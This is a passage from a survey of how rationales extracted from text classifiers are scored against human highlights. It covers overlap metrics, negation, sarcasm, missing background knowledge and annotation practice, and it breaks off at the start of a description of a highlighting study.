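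A random baseline is at least as informative as kappa, and it works with any of these scores. It should mark as many tokens as the model does, since the number of marks alone affects the score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares its highlighted tokens with an equal number of random ones in its deletion tests.

### How length and form change the score

People and attribution methods tend to produce rationales of different shapes. Wagner and Foster (2023) measured how much this matters in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Their classifier reads a sentence from a restaurant or laptop review and judges the opinion on one named aspect. For example, "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired" is positive about the location and negative about the service.

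For human rationales, Wagner and Foster used existing annotations of the words that express the opinion on each aspect, such as "good quality" in "The display is good quality". An earlier project had collected these annotations to improve classifiers, not to judge explanations. They trained a BERT classifier twelve times with different random seeds and scored each token's influence with LIME and with a gradient method. They took a fixed share of each sentence's tokens, such as the highest-scoring half, as the rationale.

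The human rationales were much less fragmented than the extracted ones. Of the human rationales, 82.4% were one continuous phrase, and only one in the test set had more than three separate pieces. When the gradient method marked half of each sentence, 8.3% of its rationales were continuous and 60.0% had more than three pieces. LIME's rationales were nearly as fragmented. The human phrases also included function words such as "the" and "of", which the gradient method mostly ranked last. Brandl and Eberle saw a similar difference in news articles about forced labour, where very common words made up 34–39% of the most influential tokens in human rationales and 12–25% of those in rationales from attribution methods.

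Wagner and Foster left function words out of the scoring, which removed one source of disagreement. Even so, the best token F1 for either method was only about 60 out of 100. Marking every word would have scored 60.6, which both methods beat only slightly, and not in all twelve runs.

Much of the mismatch came from the length of the extracted rationales. Most human rationales covered less than 30% of the sentence, but about a quarter covered half or more, so no fixed share could suit them all. When Wagner and Foster chose the best length separately for each sentence, average F1 rose to 81.1 for the gradient method and 84.2 for LIME. This shows that the words ranked most influential were often the ones people had highlighted, but the cut-off was in the wrong place.

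These two figures are upper limits, though, because choosing the best length requires knowing the human highlights. Choosing it this way would raise even a random ranking's score. In a ten-word text with one highlighted word, marking every word gives an F1 of 0.18, while a random ranking averages 0.40 with the best cut-off. Wagner and Foster did not report how random rankings score when their lengths are chosen the same way, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to the methods.

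Some of the remaining disagreement came from words that name the aspect. The words that both people and the gradient method marked were mostly opinion words such as "great", "love" and "not". Those that only the gradient method marked often included "food", "laptop" and "service". In the sentence about the location and the service, "service" expresses no opinion, so the annotators had no reason to mark it. But a classifier predicting the sentiment toward the service needs that word to tell which of the two opinions applies. Wagner and Foster offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it separately. If they are right, the method lost precision for correctly marking words the classifier used.

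Their masking experiments also show that a mediocre overlap score is a poor measure of a rationale's usefulness to a classifier. They hid parts of the sentences and trained new classifiers on what was left. Classifiers that saw only the quarter of the words that LIME ranked highest reached 82.6% accuracy, close to the 84.6% for full sentences. When only that quarter was hidden, accuracy fell to 69.3%, the same as with the whole sentence hidden. LIME's words therefore contained nearly all the information that a classifier could use. Hiding the human rationales instead left accuracy at 78.1%, partly because opinions on other aspects of the same product often had the same sentiment.

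### Evidence that the annotator did not mark

A model can also score badly for marking different evidence that is just as good as the annotator's. For example, this 20-word review gives its verdict twice: "A dreadful film about two brothers who rob a bank in Ohio; by the end I wanted my money back." If the annotator marks "a dreadful film" and the model marks "I wanted my money back", most readers would accept either phrase as the reason for a negative label. But the phrases share no words, so F1 and IoU are both 0, and kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance.

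None of these scores takes the meaning of the words into account. *Disagreeing Rationales* lists this as a weakness of token F1 and IoU F1, which compare tokens and so miss phrases that are equivalent in meaning. A model that marked "Ohio" and four other words of plot would get the same F1 as the model that marked "I wanted my money back".

Exhaustive highlighting helps, but it doesn't remove the penalty. If the annotator had marked both phrases, the model's precision would be perfect, its recall 5/8 and its F1 0.77. The model would still lose points for leaving out "a dreadful film", even though one verdict is enough to justify the label. That penalty makes sense in content moderation, where the rationale should cover every insult, but a reader checking a film review's label needs only one good reason. Researchers can test how often texts repeat their evidence in this way by deleting the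 human highlight and seeing whether a classifier still gets the label right.

### What new methods still report

Papers still usually cite these scores as evidence that a new method produces sensible rationales. In their experiments with A2I, Liu and colleagues report precision, recall and F1, and set the length of the rationales close to that of the human ones. This removes most of the length problem, but it also means the model doesn't determine how much text to mark.

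The MaRC method is an example of how much can depend on such choices. Brinner and Zarrieß introduced it in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2023), two years before their self-training model, and posted the paper again in 2025. Both methods fade out words to find the phrases a classifier needs for its label. But MaRC works on one text and one trained classifier at a time, and it adjusts the word weights separately for each text instead of training a model to predict them.

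On the film reviews, MaRC had a token F1 of 0.473, while LIME and the other attribution methods scored between 0.425 and 0.436. To decide how many words each method should mark, Brinner and Zarrieß fitted a small model to the human highlights of the other test reviews. By their count, the highlights in this test set cover 31.4% of the words, so marking every word would give an F1 of about 0.48. MaRC did no better than that, and the other methods did worse.

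The original paper reports no random baseline, but Brinner and Zarrieß included one when they retested MaRC for their self-training paper. The table shows token F1 on the same film reviews under three rules for how much text to mark.

| Number of words marked | Random | LIME | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the annotators marked | 0.312 | 0.369 | 0.423 |
| 5% to 95% of the review, averaged | 0.326 | 0.361 | 0.404 |
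| Predicted from highlights of other reviews | not reported | 0.436 | 0.473 |

MaRC clearly beat random under both rules that allow the comparison, while LIME beat it by only 0.04 to 0.06. The same method's score also varied by 0.07 depending on the rule, more than the gap between MaRC and LIME under any one rule. IoU F1 is better evidence for MaRC. In the original paper, MaRC scored 0.163 on this measure and the next best method scored 0.125. Marking the whole review would not have raised the score, because a single phrase that long would match almost no human phrase.

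## Reversed polarity and shifts of context

A classifier can misread a text even when the text contains all the evidence for the correct label. Bhat and colleagues noticed four recurring problems in texts that their model had mislabelled: shifts of context, satire or sarcasm, reasons that depend on background knowledge, and noisy or incomplete human rationales. They gave examples but no counts, so the list doesn't show how common each problem is. They also looked only at mislabelled texts, so they would miss cases where the model misread a phrase but still got the label right.

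### Three film reviews

One of the mislabelled reviews praises a Canadian film about the end of the world, but the model called the review negative. Much of the text describes the plot, with its "rioting" and "chaos", and even the admiring first line contains the word "damned". The reviewer's opinion is in the phrases that call the film "good" and "highly unique and emotional" and its characters "compelling". A correct rationale would contain those phrases and nothing from the plot, because a grim story doesn't make a review negative.

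The model also gave a negative label to a favourable review of "edtv", a comedy about a man whose whole life is on television. The reviewer had "discouragingly low" expectations after seeing the previews, but was "pleasantly surprised" by a "fresh, insightful" and often hilarious film. The negative words do express the reviewer's opinion, but only the one held before seeing the film. A correct rationale needs the later opinion. "Pleasantly surprised" is probably the best single phrase because it also conveys the change of mind. *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002), an early study of sentiment classification, describes the opposite pattern, "thwarted expectations", in which a reviewer lists everything that should have made a film good, then says that it isn't.

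The third review begins "Though good-looking" and credits the film with lavish sets and "luscious cinematography". It then says that these "can do little to compensate for the emotional wasteland" and that the film "isn't the best choice" to show off Jodie Foster's acting. The model labelled the review positive. Many words in the excerpt usually signal praise, but "though" makes the first few a concession, "isn't" reverses "best", and "jaw-droppingly brilliant" describes *Contact*, an earlier Foster film. A correct rationale would contain the "emotional wasteland" clause and the whole phrase "isn't the best choice".

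Bhat and colleagues didn't test whether these words caused the errors, for instance by deleting the plot sentences and checking whether the label changed. Some errors may have a simpler cause, since their model processed at most 512 tokens and presumably never reached the end of many reviews. The reviews come from Pang and Lee's *A Sentimental Education* (2004), which found that the last few sentences of a review were a much better guide to its label than the first few.

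### What marked words leave out

A rationale marks words but doesn't record how they combine. If a model marks only "good" in a review that says "not good", a reader will think the reviewer meant the opposite. Since token F1 counts every token equally, marking "good" alone still scores 0.67 against a human rationale of "not good".

Attribution methods have a related difficulty because most of them give each word its own score. Suppose that positive scores favour a positive label, and that a classifier's score for a short text is:

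- 0 when "not" and "good" are both hidden
- 2 when only "good" is visible
- −0.5 when only "not" is visible
- −1.5 when both are visible

If "not" and "good" acted separately, their scores of −0.5 and 2 would add up to 1.5. The actual score is −1.5, and the difference of −3 is the interaction between the two words. A method based on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order in which the words could appear, splits this interaction equally, giving "not" −2 and "good" 0.5. A rationale made of the words that support the negative label would therefore include "not" and leave out "good", although a person needs both to understand the phrase.

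*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes using such interactions to check sentiment models, and states that a network needs fixing if "not" has no detectable interaction with the word it modifies. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) applies the same kind of subtraction to phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and concludes that an older recurrent network trained on SST had learned to handle negation. In examples from *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020), LIME's separate word scores miss the joint effect of "not" and "bad" in a review that BERT labelled positive, while a method that also scores pairs of words detects it.

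Double negatives cause the same problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, yet the classifier's score turns negative when "never" is hidden. SPEX hides many combinations of words and looks for the few with a large joint effect. On long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20% more accurately than single-word methods. But its output is a list of weighted combinations. To compare it with a human highlight, researchers would have to reduce it to a set of marked words, which removes the information about how the words combine.

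Single-token scores work better when the negation is part of a word. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) reports high scores for negative affixes, such as the "un-" in "unhappy", when they turn a word's sentiment negative.

### Plot summaries and concessions

A plot summary can mislead a classifier even without negation. Pang and Lee give the example of a heroine who "tries to protect her good name", a sentence that contains "good" but no opinion of the film. To remove such sentences, they trained a program to separate opinion from description, using 5,000 snippets from reviews and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. They then classified what remained of each review, about 60% of its words.

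Using a program to discard descriptive sentences from the reviews raised the accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier from 82.8% to 86.4%. Naive Bayes treats each word as independent evidence, so a long description can outweigh a short verdict. A support vector machine, which learns the word weights jointly, scored 87.15% on full reviews and 86.4% on the extracts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given only the discarded sentences, the two classifiers were still right 71% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A rationale taken from the plot summary may therefore be faithful, even if it looks odd to a reader.

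Misleading positive words are common in negative reviews. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, studied reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, products and research papers, and found that negative reviews contained more positive words than negative ones in every dataset, although the difference was not statistically significant on SST. Reviewers often write "not clean" or "not convincing" instead of using a negative word. In negative reviews of research papers, negations came directly before positive words about 20 times as often as before negative ones.

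On average, only 11.3% of the positive words in negative reviews came directly after a negation, so a program that attached each "not" to the next word would correct about one misleading word in nine. This may help explain why Pang and colleagues found in 2002 that tagging negated words made almost no difference to accuracy. They tagged every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" after "not" counted as a different word from ordinary "good".

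To find out how the other positive words were used, Aithal and Tan trained BERT classifiers on full reviews and applied them to single sentences. In negative reviews, the classifiers judged 65.2% of the sentences with positive words to be negative. Aithal and Tan infer that most positive words are negated in some way, perhaps by a more distant phrase such as "fail to". That reading is generous, because the classifiers judged 73.1% of *all* sentences in negative reviews to be negative, so sentences with positive words were negative less often than average. A sentence with a positive word can also be negative because of an unrelated complaint. In the negative film reviews from IMDb, only 56.1% of the sentences with positive words were judged negative, even with the whole sentence as input. Many of the rest are probably concessions or plot description.

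### When the label and the rationale disagree

Bhat and colleagues' model correctly labelled a negative review that says "nor is there anything outstandingly good about it". Suppose a model labels this review negative and its rationale is "outstandingly good". If the model reads the whole review to choose the label, it may have relied on "nor" or on another complaint, in which case the rationale gives the wrong reason. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only those two words, so it must have learned to associate them with negative reviews, perhaps through a code or a spurious correlation.

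The correlation could come from negation itself. "Convincing" is one of the positive words that most often follow a negation in Aithal and Tan's negative reviews of research papers. A predictor that receives only "convincing" might therefore output "negative" and usually be right, but it would probably mislabel a review that calls a paper convincing.

A model can also give a wrong label with a sensible rationale. Suppose it labels the Jodie Foster review positive but marks "emotional wasteland". It may have given this deciding phrase too little weight, or the part of the model that marks words may have little influence on the label. In both cases the rationale matches the human one, and someone trying to fix the model learns little from it. A faithful rationale might instead be "lavish" and "luscious", which would look wrong to a reader.

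*XPROAX* (2021) gives an example of a rationale that looked poor but helped diagnose an error. A classifier had labelled a text positive despite a negation, and both LIME and the paper's own method identified "worth" as the main reason. This suggested that the classifier was ignoring "n't". Replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the decision, so the classifier could handle negation but not the contraction.

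A model can also appear wrong because the dataset's label is wrong. An Amazon customer wrote "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months", and the dataset labels the review positive. A model that predicts "negative" and marks "completely broke off" has a sensible rationale and arguably the right label, but its label is scored as incorrect.

### Errors that several classifiers share

The rope review comes from *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (2024), by de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues. They adapted BERT to one set of Amazon product reviews and two sets of short film reviews, PangMovie and VaderMovie. They then collected texts that BERT and four other classifiers, all using BERT's representations, had labelled differently from the dataset. Eight people with backgrounds in computer science or linguistics examined 60 of these texts from each dataset,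 and four of them judged each text. They saw both the model's label and the dataset's, decided which was wrong, and chose a reason from a list.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Model judged wrong | Dataset label judged wrong | Model missed usable cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| PangMovie | 19 | 65% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| VaderMovie | 19 | almost 80% | 6.7% | 36.7% |

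The 33% figure is a share of the hardest errors, not of all Amazon labels. Those labels come from customers' star ratings, so "wrong" means the text doesn't support the rating, though the customer may still have meant to give it.

The last column covers texts that had enough evidence for the right label and were neither sarcastic nor evenly mixed. These texts are the closest match to the failures in this section. The evaluators sorted 52 of them by linguistic cause. For the Amazon reviews, comparisons and contrasts accounted for just over half of the errors, and negation was another major cause. One reviewer wrote "Can't turn off the unit" and then praised the charger. In VaderMovie, a third of the errors involved missing world knowledge, and the next most common cause was intensifying words, such as "too" in "too original to be ignored". Idioms and newly coined words caused more than a third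 of the errors in PangMovie. These comparisons are based on only 14 to 22 texts per dataset.

The causes of errors also differed between product and film reviews in the wider sample. Evenly mixed opinions, such as "Expensive but won't oxidize metal", were the most common cause of Amazon errors, at 30%. Sarcasm was almost absent among the Amazon errors but was a major cause of errors in the film reviews. Rationales for mixed reviews are hard to judge, because "expensive" is a sensible reason for one label and "won't oxidize metal" for the other. The film texts in this study are very short, so they provide little evidence about long plot summaries like the one in the Canadian review.

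De Andrade and colleagues report 81.7% agreement between evaluators and say that their categories explain 80% to 85% of the errors. Both figures measure how often the evaluators reached a consensus on the reason for an error, and the 81.7% is the lowest rate, from 49 of the 60 Amazon texts. Two matching votes out of four counted as a consensus if the other two evaluators disagreed with each other, and the figures are not corrected for chance. No one rewrote the texts to test whether removing a contrast or negation fixed the label, so the categories are informed judgements about what makes a text difficult rather than tested explanations of the errors.

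### Negation in recent models

Recent work still finds that sentiment classifiers rely heavily on single words. *UNMASK* (2026) lists the ten strongest features in a classifier trained on a two-label version of SST. Nine are sets of single words, such as "terrific" and "awful", and only one is a set of phrases, such as "not enough" and "little insight". The paper links this to SST's short sentences. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) includes a negative review whose author "had high hopes" and thought that two stars together "should be good already". The token with the highest attribution score is "good", although the reviewer used it to describe an expectation.

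Attribution methods can make similar mistakes on larger language models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested several methods on Llama and Mistral models. In one negative film review, their own method, Grad-ELLM, marked the whole phrase "very little positive", while others tended to mark "positive" alone or words near it.

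That single example was chosen to illustrate a new method, and the broader results are less encouraging. In one test, Huang and Chan blanked out words at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be removed, and measured how much the model's output changed. On SST, random scores did better than all eight attribution methods for one model and better than seven of them for the other. So when a method marks "positive" and skips "very little", the model may have handled the phrase correctly and the method may be at fault.

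But language models do misread negation, at least outside sentiment analysis. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and tested whether they preferred a right answer to a wrong one. The models chose correctly 92% to 97% of the time without negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, where guessing would give 50%.

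Yet adding the negation moved the models' preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, though often not far enough to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which favoured words commonly associated with the negated one. Disabling that attention raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. A wrong label could come with a sensible rationale in this way. Marking "not" would be accurate, because it did influence the model, but other associations were stronger.

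Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including newer commercial ones, in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation, and checked whether the answer changed. For example, a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" is anything except Madrid. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across all the models. The six open-weight models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

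Neither experiment used reviews or required a model to highlight its evidence. Questions like the one about Spain, where the only clue is one small word, are also rare in ordinary writing. A reviewer who calls a film "not good" usually gives other reasons for disliking it, so a model that ignores "not" may still choose the right label. Its rationale could then be wrong without lowering its accuracy.

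## Sarcasm and knowledge that is not in the text

Some texts do not contain the reason for their label, so no rationale extracted from them can include it. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) gives an example of a sarcastic comment that consists entirely of praise: "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness."

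An annotator who has to highlight the reason for the label "sarcastic" can only mark the praise, perhaps "truly charming" and "warmth of human goodness". These words are a useful cue because the praise is suspiciously lavish, but an annotator who thought the comment was sincere would mark the same words to explain why it is positive. To read the praise as criticism, a reader has to know that the publication is unpleasant, recognize that the writer expects readers to know this, and infer that the writer must mean the opposite, and none of these steps is in the comment.

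Overlap scores don't measure the gap. A classifier could label the comment sincere and still mark exactly the words that the annotator marked as the reason for "sarcastic". Its token F1 would be 1, even though its label is wrong.

### What sarcasm depends on

Sarcasm usually involves a clash between the words and the situation, knowledge that the writer and reader share, and an intention to be understood as sarcastic. A rationale can often include the clash. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2018) gives the example "I love waiting at the doctor's office for hours". Nearly every reader knows that waiting for hours is tedious, so a rationale containing "love" and "waiting" works well enough.

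In another of their examples, a Twitter user explains that plane window shades stay open during take-off and landing so that people can see any fire. Someone replies "awesome one more reason to feel really great about flying". The reply contains only praise. The mention of fire is in the earlier tweet, so a rationale can include it only if the classifier's input contains both tweets.

Writers sometimes mark sarcasm with a hashtag such as "#sarcasm" or, on Reddit, with "/s". Researchers often use these markers as labels and normally remove them from the text that the classifier reads. Without them, even people often guess wrong. *iSarcasm* is a set of tweets that their writers labeled as sarcastic or not. *iSarcasm* (2019) reports that other readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets in its test set. Of the 111 tweets those readers thought were sarcastic, 50 were not meant that way. If they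 had highlighted their reasons for calling a tweet sarcastic, nearly half of their highlights would have explained sarcasm that the writer did not intend.

Some kinds of sarcasm also provide fewer clues than others. For *Sarc7* (2025), four trained annotators sorted the sarcastic half of a set of 690 lines from television shows into seven types. Deadpan, polite and brooding sarcasm were the hardest to label consistently.

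Sometimes the cue is in the text, but only people from a particular community recognise it. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that in Nigerian public discussion, a switch from Standard English to Pidgin can itself be a sign of sarcasm. An annotator can highlight the Pidgin words, but an outsider won't know from the highlight that the switch matters.

### Missing background knowledge in earlier models

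Ghosh and colleagues trained recurrent networks to detect sarcasm in online discussions, sometimes with the previous post as additional input. They examined the errors and found that the networks missed sarcasm that relied on knowledge from outside the conversation. One reply in a debate about same-sex marriage mocked how the other side defined "equal protection". It mentioned the 14th Amendment to the US Constitution but did not say what the amendment guarantees or why people argue about it. In other posts the missing knowledge was more ordinary, such as how a footballer had played in recent games. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how common this kind of error was.

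The researchers also asked five crowd workers to choose the sentence that best expressed the sarcasm in each of 160 posts. The workers' majority choice matched the sentence that received the most attention from the network in 25% of the debate forum posts and 13% of the Reddit posts. The posts had three to seven sentences, so picking one at random would match between 14% and 33% of the time. Attention therefore gave little indication of where people saw the sarcasm, although Ghosh and colleagues suggest that many Reddit posts had more than one sarcastic sentence.

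### Attribution scores and the Morgan Freeman joke

Attribution methods can show which words pushed a model towards a wrong label. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, tried this on a version of Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, which they had trained on replies from a Reddit politics forum. The model was 83.5% accurate, about the same as the average person in an earlier test on this dataset. The researchers applied SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, to some of its errors and found three categories:

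- In **general errors**, the model misunderstood the sarcasm. In one case, a word in the reply favoured the label "sarcastic", but the post it answered outweighed that word.
- In **contextual errors**, the model seemed to lack information from outside the thread.
- In **labelling errors**, the dataset was probably wrong. It counts "ummmm, awesome!" as sincere, presumably because the author didn't add "/s".

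One contextual error involved the post "Morgan Freeman endorses Clinton" and the reply "I'm officially an atheist now". The reply is sarcastic, but the model labelled it sincere. According to SHAP, the words about Freeman pushed the model towards "sarcastic", but the words about atheism pushed it more strongly towards "sincere". Gole and Miranskyy think the joke refers to the film *Bruce Almighty*, in which Freeman played God. They suggest that the model either did not know this or did not apply it.

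SHAP scores only words in the input, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations. A more direct test would be to add a sentence about Freeman's role to the thread and check whether the label changes.

The example also shows how overlap scores can mislead. A person explaining the joke would probably mark "Morgan Freeman" and "atheist". A rationale made of the words with the largest SHAP scores in either direction could well contain the same three words and get an F1 of 1, even though the model got the label wrong. A rationale limited to words that supported the model's own label might contain only "atheist" and get an F1 of 0.5, which is still fairly high for a wrong prediction.

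This evidence is limited because one person interpreted the attributions and the study doesn't say how many errors were in each category. Gole and Miranskyy also found no significant difference in the number of named entities (such as people and places) between the misclassified texts and the full test set. One might expect a difference if missing knowledge about public figures caused most of the errors, although much background knowledge doesn't involve names.

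### A system that looks for the clash

Inoshita and Mizuno built a system specifically to find the clash between words and situation. It prompts a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to do four separate jobs:

1. Score the literal meaning of the text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).
2. Invent a plausible situation in which someone might write it.
3. Score how people would normally evaluate that situation, again from −1 to 1.
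4. Score from 0 to 1 how well the text fits a sarcastic intention.

The system subtracts the third score from the first to measure the clash. A logistic regression, a simple formula with learned weights, combines the clash with the intention score to decide the label. On three datasets, the system averaged 75.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% when GPT-4.1-mini answered directly. Replacing the mini model with the full-size GPT-4.1 raised this only to 75.1%.

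The comment about the charming publication is one of the system's errors. The table compares that comment's scores with those for a sincere post in which someone politely interrupts a debate to correct a mistake.

| | Polite correction | Charming publication |
|---|---|---|
| Literal meaning | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Normal evaluation | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Size of the clash | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Sarcastic intention | 0.10 | 0.10 |
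| System's label | Not sarcastic | Not sarcastic |
| Correct label | Not sarcastic | Sarcastic |

The system found a clash in the sincere post but none in the sarcastic one, because it had to guess the situation from the comment alone, and the sarcastic comment is full of praise. Inoshita and Mizuno regard this as an inherent weakness of their design. The test may also be weak, since someone who saw only those two sentences and didn't know which publication they were about could reasonably take them as sincere.

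### World knowledge outside sarcasm

Texts that are not sarcastic can also depend on unstated facts. Bhat et al. and de Andrade et al. both list missing background knowledge as one cause of their classifiers' errors. Three constructed examples show how it affects the overlap score.

In a pair of sentences in the style of e-SNLI, the first might be "A woman walks her dachshund through the snow" and the second "An animal is outdoors". The second follows from the first, but only for someone who knows that a dachshund is an animal and that snow is normally outdoors. An annotator might mark "dachshund", "snow", "animal" and "outdoors". One model might ignore the first sentence, because it has learned that vague second sentences usually follow, and mark "animal" and "outdoors". Another might make the right inference and mark "dachshund" and "snow". Each model marks two of the annotator's four words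 and no others, so both have an F1 of 0.67.

Suppose a reviewer calls a film "this year's *Battlefield Earth*", after a science-fiction film from 2000 that critics panned. An annotator who knows the older film marks its title as the reason for a negative label. A model that has learned about the film's poor reception would mark the title too, but so might a model that has only learned that the title appears in many negative reviews. A third model might treat any comparison with a well-known film as praise, mark the title and label the review positive. All three would score 1 because they marked the same words as the annotator. An annotator who had never heard of the film might leave the title unmarked, and a model that correctly interpreted the comparison would then lose points for marking it.

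In the last example, a model checks the claim "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" against the passage "She won the prize in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1911". The passage doesn't say who "she" is, but a person who found it on Curie's Wikipedia page would know, and would mark the whole sentence as support for the claim. (FEVER includes a similar human rationale, which leaves out the title of the album it is about.) A model might choose the label using only information about Curie's prizes from its training data, and still mark the sentence. Its F1 would be 1, the same as for a model that used the passage. Changing the passage so that it mentions only one prize would help to distinguish the two models, since only the one that used the passage should change its label.

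In all three examples, the human highlight is reasonable. It marks the words that prompted the annotator's inference but not the knowledge behind it, so a model's agreement with the highlight does not show that the model has that knowledge.

### How well recent language models detect sarcasm

Good language models can detect sarcasm that consists mostly of praise if the text contains enough clues. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 low-cost models on 1,000 short posts about academic research. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and the sarcastic ones used exaggerated praise to criticise a study. Haman kept only the posts that these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled the same way, then checked them all by hand.

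The posts included 500 sarcastic ones that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had mislabelled. The ten models that agreed most with the labels overall recognised 96% to 100% of these. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised only 4%. On an easier set with equal numbers of five kinds of post, the 59 models found, on average, 52% of the sarcastic posts and at least 93% of each other kind. Haman ran the tests in September 2025, so the results don't cover models released since.

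In one post, the writer was "deeply impressed" by a study of mindfulness before exams, which had found "a statistically significant 0.8-point gain on a 100-point test". Only 11 of the 59 models detected the sarcasm, and the rest labelled the post as genuine praise. A much better highlight is possible here than in the example of the charming publication, because the text contains both the praise and the feeble result. Readers still have to know that 0.8 points out of 100 is a trivial improvement, but most would.

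The scores near 100% therefore apply to sarcasm that is clear from the text. Haman removed any post on which the three strong models disagreed, which probably excluded most cases like the charming publication.

Results on texts by human writers have been lower. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAM-SD*, report an average macro-F1 (the mean of the two labels' F1 scores) of 77.7 out of 100 on four sarcasm datasets. Their system makes several calls to GPT-4o, which scored 67.8 when asked directly. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may do better, but missing information also limits the scores. On the dataset of lines from television shows, 60% of the system's errors were sarcastic lines that it missed. The researchers attribute this to the lack of tone of voice and facial expressions in the transcripts.

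None of this establishes whether the words a model cites contain the reason for its label. Haman asked the models only for labels. The closest recent evidence is about video. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can label a clip correctly and justify the label with an eye roll or mocking tone that isn't there. They trained a separate model to score whether the cited evidence was in the clip, and rewarded their sarcasm detector for evidence that scored well. When people compared explanations on how well they matched what was visible, they tended to prefer those from the rewarded detector.

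A model that quotes a text accurately can't invent evidence in this way, but an accurate quotation can still fail to explain sarcasm, as "truly charming" does in the comment about the publication.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to add a short written note to the highlight, stating the missing fact and the inference. For the Freeman joke, the note might say that he played God in a film, so the writer is joking that God has endorsed Clinton. But comparing a note's words with those of a reference note is a poor way to judge it. *ToXCL* (2024), which generates explanations of implicitly toxic posts, found that its explanations often had the same meaning as the reference but different wording, so standard word-overlap scores undervalued them.

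A note can also be plausible without being faithful. Zhou, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 200 explanations from each of several systems, and their system averaged 4.43 out of 5, against 3.20 for plain GPT-4o. GPT-4o had also written the explanations, and it rated qualities such as coherence and completeness, so the scores are weak evidence of faithfulness.

Another remedy is to add the missing context to the input, where a rationale can mark it. There is fairly good evidence that this improves labels. When Ghosh and colleagues gave their networks the previous post, F1 for sarcastic posts rose from 80.7 to 83.9 on one set of forum debates. The previous post did not help when they trained on Reddit and tested on a debate forum. *Context-Aware Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting for Sarcasm Detection* (Iskandardinata, Christian and Suhartono, 2025) adds retrieved information to a language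 model's prompt, and *The Register Gap* cites gains of up to 9.87% in macro-F1 for this kind of method. *Nek Minit* (2025), which covers Australian and Indian English, reports that looking up outside knowledge reduced context-related failures when models explained sarcasm.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues use retrieval to find labelled texts rather than facts, along with a language model's reasons for the labels. Removing this step lowered their average macro-F1 by 2.7 points, while removing a separate step, in which GPT-4o supplies relevant facts about the people and events in the text, lowered it by 2.4. The retrieved examples can mislead the system. In one case, it found sarcastic tweets that resembled a sincere one mainly because they too mentioned other users, and it then labelled the sincere tweet sarcastic with 85% confidence.

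Adding context also makes existing human highlights less suitable for scoring a model's rationales. Suppose someone adds the sentence "Morgan Freeman played God in *Bruce Almighty*" to the thread, and a model marks "played God" as well as the three words the annotator marked in the original. The model's rationale is more informative, but its F1 falls from 1 to 0.75. Annotators would need to highlight the expanded text to make the comparison fair.

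The simplest change would be to let annotators choose "reason not in the text". At present, a blank highlight can mean several things. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes a dataset in which annotators marked the toxic words in website comments, and 485 of the 7,939 training comments have no marked words. One of these comments calls some people "silver spoon parasites", which looks like an insult the annotators could have marked.

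*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) found no marked words in 6.1% of the toxic posts in this dataset and 1.8% of those in HateXplain. It gives two possible explanations: the annotators may have disagreed, so that no word got a majority, or they may have agreed that no particular words made the post toxic. Readers can't tell which from the published data. On a post with no marked words, a model that selects any word gets a precision of 0, whether that word is an obvious insult or a comma.

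If annotators could mark the reason as missing from the text, researchers could leave such texts out of the overlap score or check whether the model's output also marks the reason as missing. Neither paper tests this idea, and it would probably miss many cases. People who get the Freeman joke supply the missing fact without effort, so they may mark "atheist" without noticing that the reason is incomplete.

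## How people highlight and what they leave out

Highlighting is an imperfect measure of people's reasons for a label. The words a person marks depend on the instructions, the marking tool, and the person's care and habits. People who agree on a label often mark different words, even in film reviews that require no special knowledge.

### Ten reviews and 332 annotators

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, measured how much the set-up matters. They recruited 332 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing website, and gave everyone the same ten film reviews, which came to 2,254 words. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, then marked the words that supported their label. The experiment had three phases, with new participants in each:

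- Phase 1 compared six versions of the instructions.
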